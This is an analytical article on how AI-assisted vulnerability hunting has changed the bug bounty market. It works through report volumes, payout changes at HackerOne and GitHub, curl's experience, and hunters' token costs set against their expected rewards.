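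Talos, Cisco's threat research group, saw the same difference among attackers. Novices could use AI to create malicious tools, but with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users built far more sophisticated ones. Wider use of AI doesn't remove this gap. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions to its WordPress bounty programme whose submitters reported using AI rose from 16% to about 66% in a few months, but that figure includes both experts and beginners.

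The best evidence for taking "anyone" literally comes from a land surveyor who writes under the name Alex. In *7 CVEs, $96, and the Market That Stopped Paying*, Alex (2026) says he found real vulnerabilities without writing any code. Seven CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, is a serious achievement for an outsider. But the count alone doesn't show that a beginner can find critical bugs, because minor flaws also get CVEs, including the phpIPAM flaw, which has a severity score of 2.3.

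## What payouts, report volumes and costs show

Stephens says AI has increased the supply of bugs, payouts have fallen, and the cost of tokens may shut newcomers out. HackerOne publishes the most figures on this market, but it also sells services for handling the surge in reports. It therefore has a reason to make the surge look large and the bugs look real.

### More reports, and somewhat more bugs

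AI-driven reports began arriving at HackerOne in large numbers in February 2026, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Tony Lee, who runs the company's triage teams, wrote in November that third-quarter submissions were 130% higher than a year earlier and 22% higher than in the second quarter. Bugcrowd's submissions rose more suddenly, more than quadrupling over three weeks in March, but most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

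HackerOne's figures for the same spring are more favorable to hunters. In a press release for its validation service, the company said submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. It had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, the same share as before. By those figures, real bugs increased as fast as reports did. The share of critical and high-severity bugs also rose, from the usual 26 to 28% to 32%.

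The company's annual totals suggest much slower growth. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026, only 9% more than the 84,900 in its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, which covers the previous year. If submissions had stayed level until January and then run 76% higher for five months, with the same share valid, the annual total would have risen by about 32%. Some of the spring's reports were probably still waiting for a verdict in June, and "valid" may not mean quite the same thing as "exploitable". Even so, the evidence supports Stephens's claim that supply is up better than it supports the assumption that bugs have increased as much as reports.

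Some of the growth comes from skilled hunters getting more out of each discovery. Michael Skelton, Bugcrowd's head of operations, says in Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that hunters find one way around an access check and then use AI to try it across a customer's other sites. Access bugs that used to take years to surface in a programme can now appear within days. For the online shop, finding one leaky invoice page could quickly lead to a dozen reports, each about a different page.

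### How curl got too many good reports

curl is a free tool for transferring data, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. A small team looks after it. During 2025 junk reports to its bounty programme became so frequent that he shut the programme on 1 February 2026, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High-Quality Chaos*.

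A false report can take longer to deal with than a true one, because someone has to establish that the bug isn't there. Engineers at the security company Sophos spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce and fix a bug from one vivid report before discovering that the report was entirely made up.

curl began taking reports through HackerOne again in March, but without paying for them. The junk practically disappeared, yet the workload grew. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage from Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg called the quality higher than ever. He also wrote that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concerns about his working hours.

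Most of these better reports still don't describe a vulnerability. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April post, gives the confirmed share as around 15 or 16%. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that the team received seven reports in one April week and confirmed one. He noted that reports still tended to describe ordinary bugs and, in several recent cases, unclear documentation. Such a report may describe the code's behavior correctly and be mistaken only about whether it endangers anyone, which takes an expert to decide.

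Real vulnerabilities accumulate too. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's team scheduled fixes for 22 of them in its October release, and moved the release forward because one was particularly serious. The project now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public, where volunteers can help assess them.

*Bug bounty isn't dead, but the old model is breaking* (Jackson, Aikido) attributes the end of junk reports at curl to the end of its cash rewards. But better models arrived at about the same time, so curl alone can't settle the question. Google's experience suggests that money matters. Google was complaining of invented and trivial bugs as early as March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). In October it stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme after a surge of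 invalid AI-generated submissions, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). That programme paid for reports, and it was still receiving many invalid ones after hunters had better models.

curl also shows something awkward for hunters, which is that people will hand over good bugs for nothing. Few programs are as famous as curl, and a credited find there is probably worth something to a career. An obscure online shop couldn't count on the same generosity.

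### Whether payouts have fallen

Total payouts have risen, at least on HackerOne. The platform paid hunters $89.1 million in the year to June 2026, 10% more than the $81 million reported for the year before in SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier and that growth sped up in the third quarter (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

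The average payout per valid report barely changed, from about $954 in the earlier year to $966 in the later one. Payouts for bugs of the same severity may still have fallen slightly. If serious bugs made up a larger share of the total, as HackerOne says they did in the spring, the average should have risen more.

The return on sending in a report has probably fallen. If payouts grew 26% while submissions grew 76%, the average submission earned about 28% less. This figure is rough because the two percentages don't cover exactly the same months, and junk reports pull the average down. A careful hunter may have lost nothing, but someone sending in ordinary reports now shares the money with many more people, which is close to what Stephens describes.

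GitHub, the code-hosting company, has made the clearest cut to payouts. From 27 July it reduced its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical bug used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more and now earns $10,000. GitHub (2026) said it made the change because its queue was growing and it wanted fewer low-effort and AI-generated reports.

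GitHub also created a permanent invitation-only programme that pays $30,000 or more for a critical bug and $7,500 for a medium one, compared with $2,000 in the public programme. A hunter can qualify with one critical bug, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub now pays newcomers much less while keeping top rewards for proven hunters. This supports Stephens's claim that payouts are down, but mainly for newcomers, the group he worries about.

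The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that rewards bugs in open-source software, went further and stopped taking submissions on 27 March. HackerOne (2026), which runs it, directly attributed the problem to supply, saying that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between finding bugs and fixing them. The fund's rewards are a less reliable guide to AI's effect, because they depend on sponsors, who each contribute a percentage of their own rewards. In an example from an older Internet Bug Bounty presentation, a sponsor that pays $5,000 for a critical bug adds $500 to the pot. Four such sponsors would fund a reward of $2,000, of which the finder gets 80%, or $1,600. If two sponsors left, the finder would get $800, regardless of any change in AI's ability to find bugs.

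Stephens's assumption that demand is flat is only partly right. Sprague says the number of programmes that let hunters test AI systems has doubled in two years, so companies are buying more of some kinds of work. Their ability to fix bugs is a tighter limit. HackerOne reports that companies cut the average time to resolve a bug from 135 days to 62 over two years, yet the backlog of valid, unfixed reports grew by 131%. A company with a growing backlog has little reason to pay generously for another medium-severity bug.

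In February, the hackbot builder Joseph Thacker predicted that hunters would submit twice as many bugs in 2026 as in 2025, and that submissions would then dwindle over the next year or two as companies ran their own AI agents. HackerOne's report numbers have already exceeded his first prediction, although many of those reports aren't real bugs. There are early signs of the second. For example, Anthropic now scans curl's code through a service for important open-source projects, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

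Prices could recover if companies clear out the easy bugs first, because the remaining ones would be harder to find and duplicates would be rarer. But hunters would also have fewer bugs to sell. Thacker thinks it will be "much tougher to thrive" and doesn't predict a recovery in earnings.

### What it costs to compete

There are few good figures for what individual hunters spend. The main estimate is Stephens's range of hundreds to thousands a month. The closest thing to a company's accounts comes from FireCompass (2026), which sells automated security testing. It says it spent about $5,000 a month on computing to run its hackbot on HackerOne and reached third place on a US leaderboard for businesses testing web applications. That figure is the vendor's own and excludes the wages of the people who checked each finding before submission.

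The bot filed 150 reports in the second quarter. Programmes had accepted 19 by the end of the period, while 58 were duplicates and 18 were still pending. Three months of computing cost $15,000, or about $790 per accepted report. The 19 reports would bring in about $20,700 at the average bounty of $1,090 in HackerOne's 2025 report. That leaves less than $6,000 for three months of daily human review. Nearly two-thirds of the reports with a severity rating were high or critical, so the real income may have been higher, but FireCompass doesn't publish it.

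GitHub's reward cut shows how much the same token bill can matter to different hunters. The new public reward for a medium bug is $2,000 and the cut was at least half, so the old reward must have been at least $4,000. The table assumes that tokens are the hunter's only expense and that GitHub accepts every report as new and medium severity. The three monthly bills are illustrative, and the largest matches FireCompass's.

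| Monthly token bill | Bugs needed at the old public rate | Bugs needed at the new public rate | Bugs needed at the invitation-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | One every 20 months | One every 10 months | One every 37 months |
| $1,000 | One every 4 months | One every 2 months | One every 7 or 8 months |
| $5,000 | 1.25 a month | 2.5 a month | Two every 3 months |

For the old public rate these are upper limits, because the reward may have been more than $4,000.

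Duplicates make it much harder for a hunter to cover her costs. Three-quarters of the genuine bugs FireCompass found were duplicates. At that rate, a hunter with a $1,000 monthly bill would need to find two medium-severity bugs a month to cover it at GitHub's new public rate, rather than one every two months. With a $5,000 monthly bill, she would need to find ten a month. GitHub pays well compared with Sophos, which paid $59,400 for just over 52 reports in 2025, or a little over $1,100 each, in a programme with about 420 participants.

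An obvious reply to Stephens is that nobody has to spend thousands. A hunter known as Aituglo, quoted in YesWeHack's *‘AI a force multiplier not a replacement’*, says his fellow hunters are all buying Claude Max, a subscription from Anthropic. In the same roundup, the security researcher LiveOverflow argues that a small model that finds a bug 50% of the time is a better buy than a large one that finds it 90% of the time at ten times the price. Four runs of the small model would have about a 94% chance of finding the bug for less than half the price of one run of the large model, provided the runs didn't keep making the same mistake. The local model that found the phpIPAM flaw every time is a practical example.

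This is a good answer to the claim that hunters need expensive models to find bugs, but a weaker one about income, because hunters also have to report a bug first to get paid. Using more tokens doesn't always solve that problem. FireCompass blames its duplicates mostly on having one shift of human reviewers a day, which left real findings in a queue while competitors filed the same bugs. A lone hunter who checks her own results immediately might sometimes beat a company with a much larger budget.

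YesWeHack's survey of hunters found that 91% use AI tools for bug bounties, and 94% reported benefits such as finding bugs faster. YesWeHack sells companies access to hunters, so it has an interest in showing that they thrive with AI. The survey was done around the end of 2025, before the surge in reports, and it measured use rather than profit. If nearly everyone uses AI, it no longer gives a hunter much of an advantage.

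YesWeHack's *They said AI would kill Bug Bounty. The data says otherwise* (2026) warns companies that token bills grow with activity rather than results. Bug bounty hunters face the same risk, and a beginner may pay for tokens for months before earning her first reward.

Newcomers now face barriers besides the cost of tokens. HackerOne requires hunters to verify their identity before submitting to bounty programmes, and Bugcrowd reviews accounts that send ten invalid reports in a row. GitHub gives hunters without a sufficient record up to four initial submissions. If each of a beginner's reports independently had a 12.7% chance of acceptance, the same rate as FireCompass's, she would have about a 42% chance of getting at least one of four accepted. She could improve those odds by learning to tell real bugs from convincing mistakes, but not by switching to a cheaper model.
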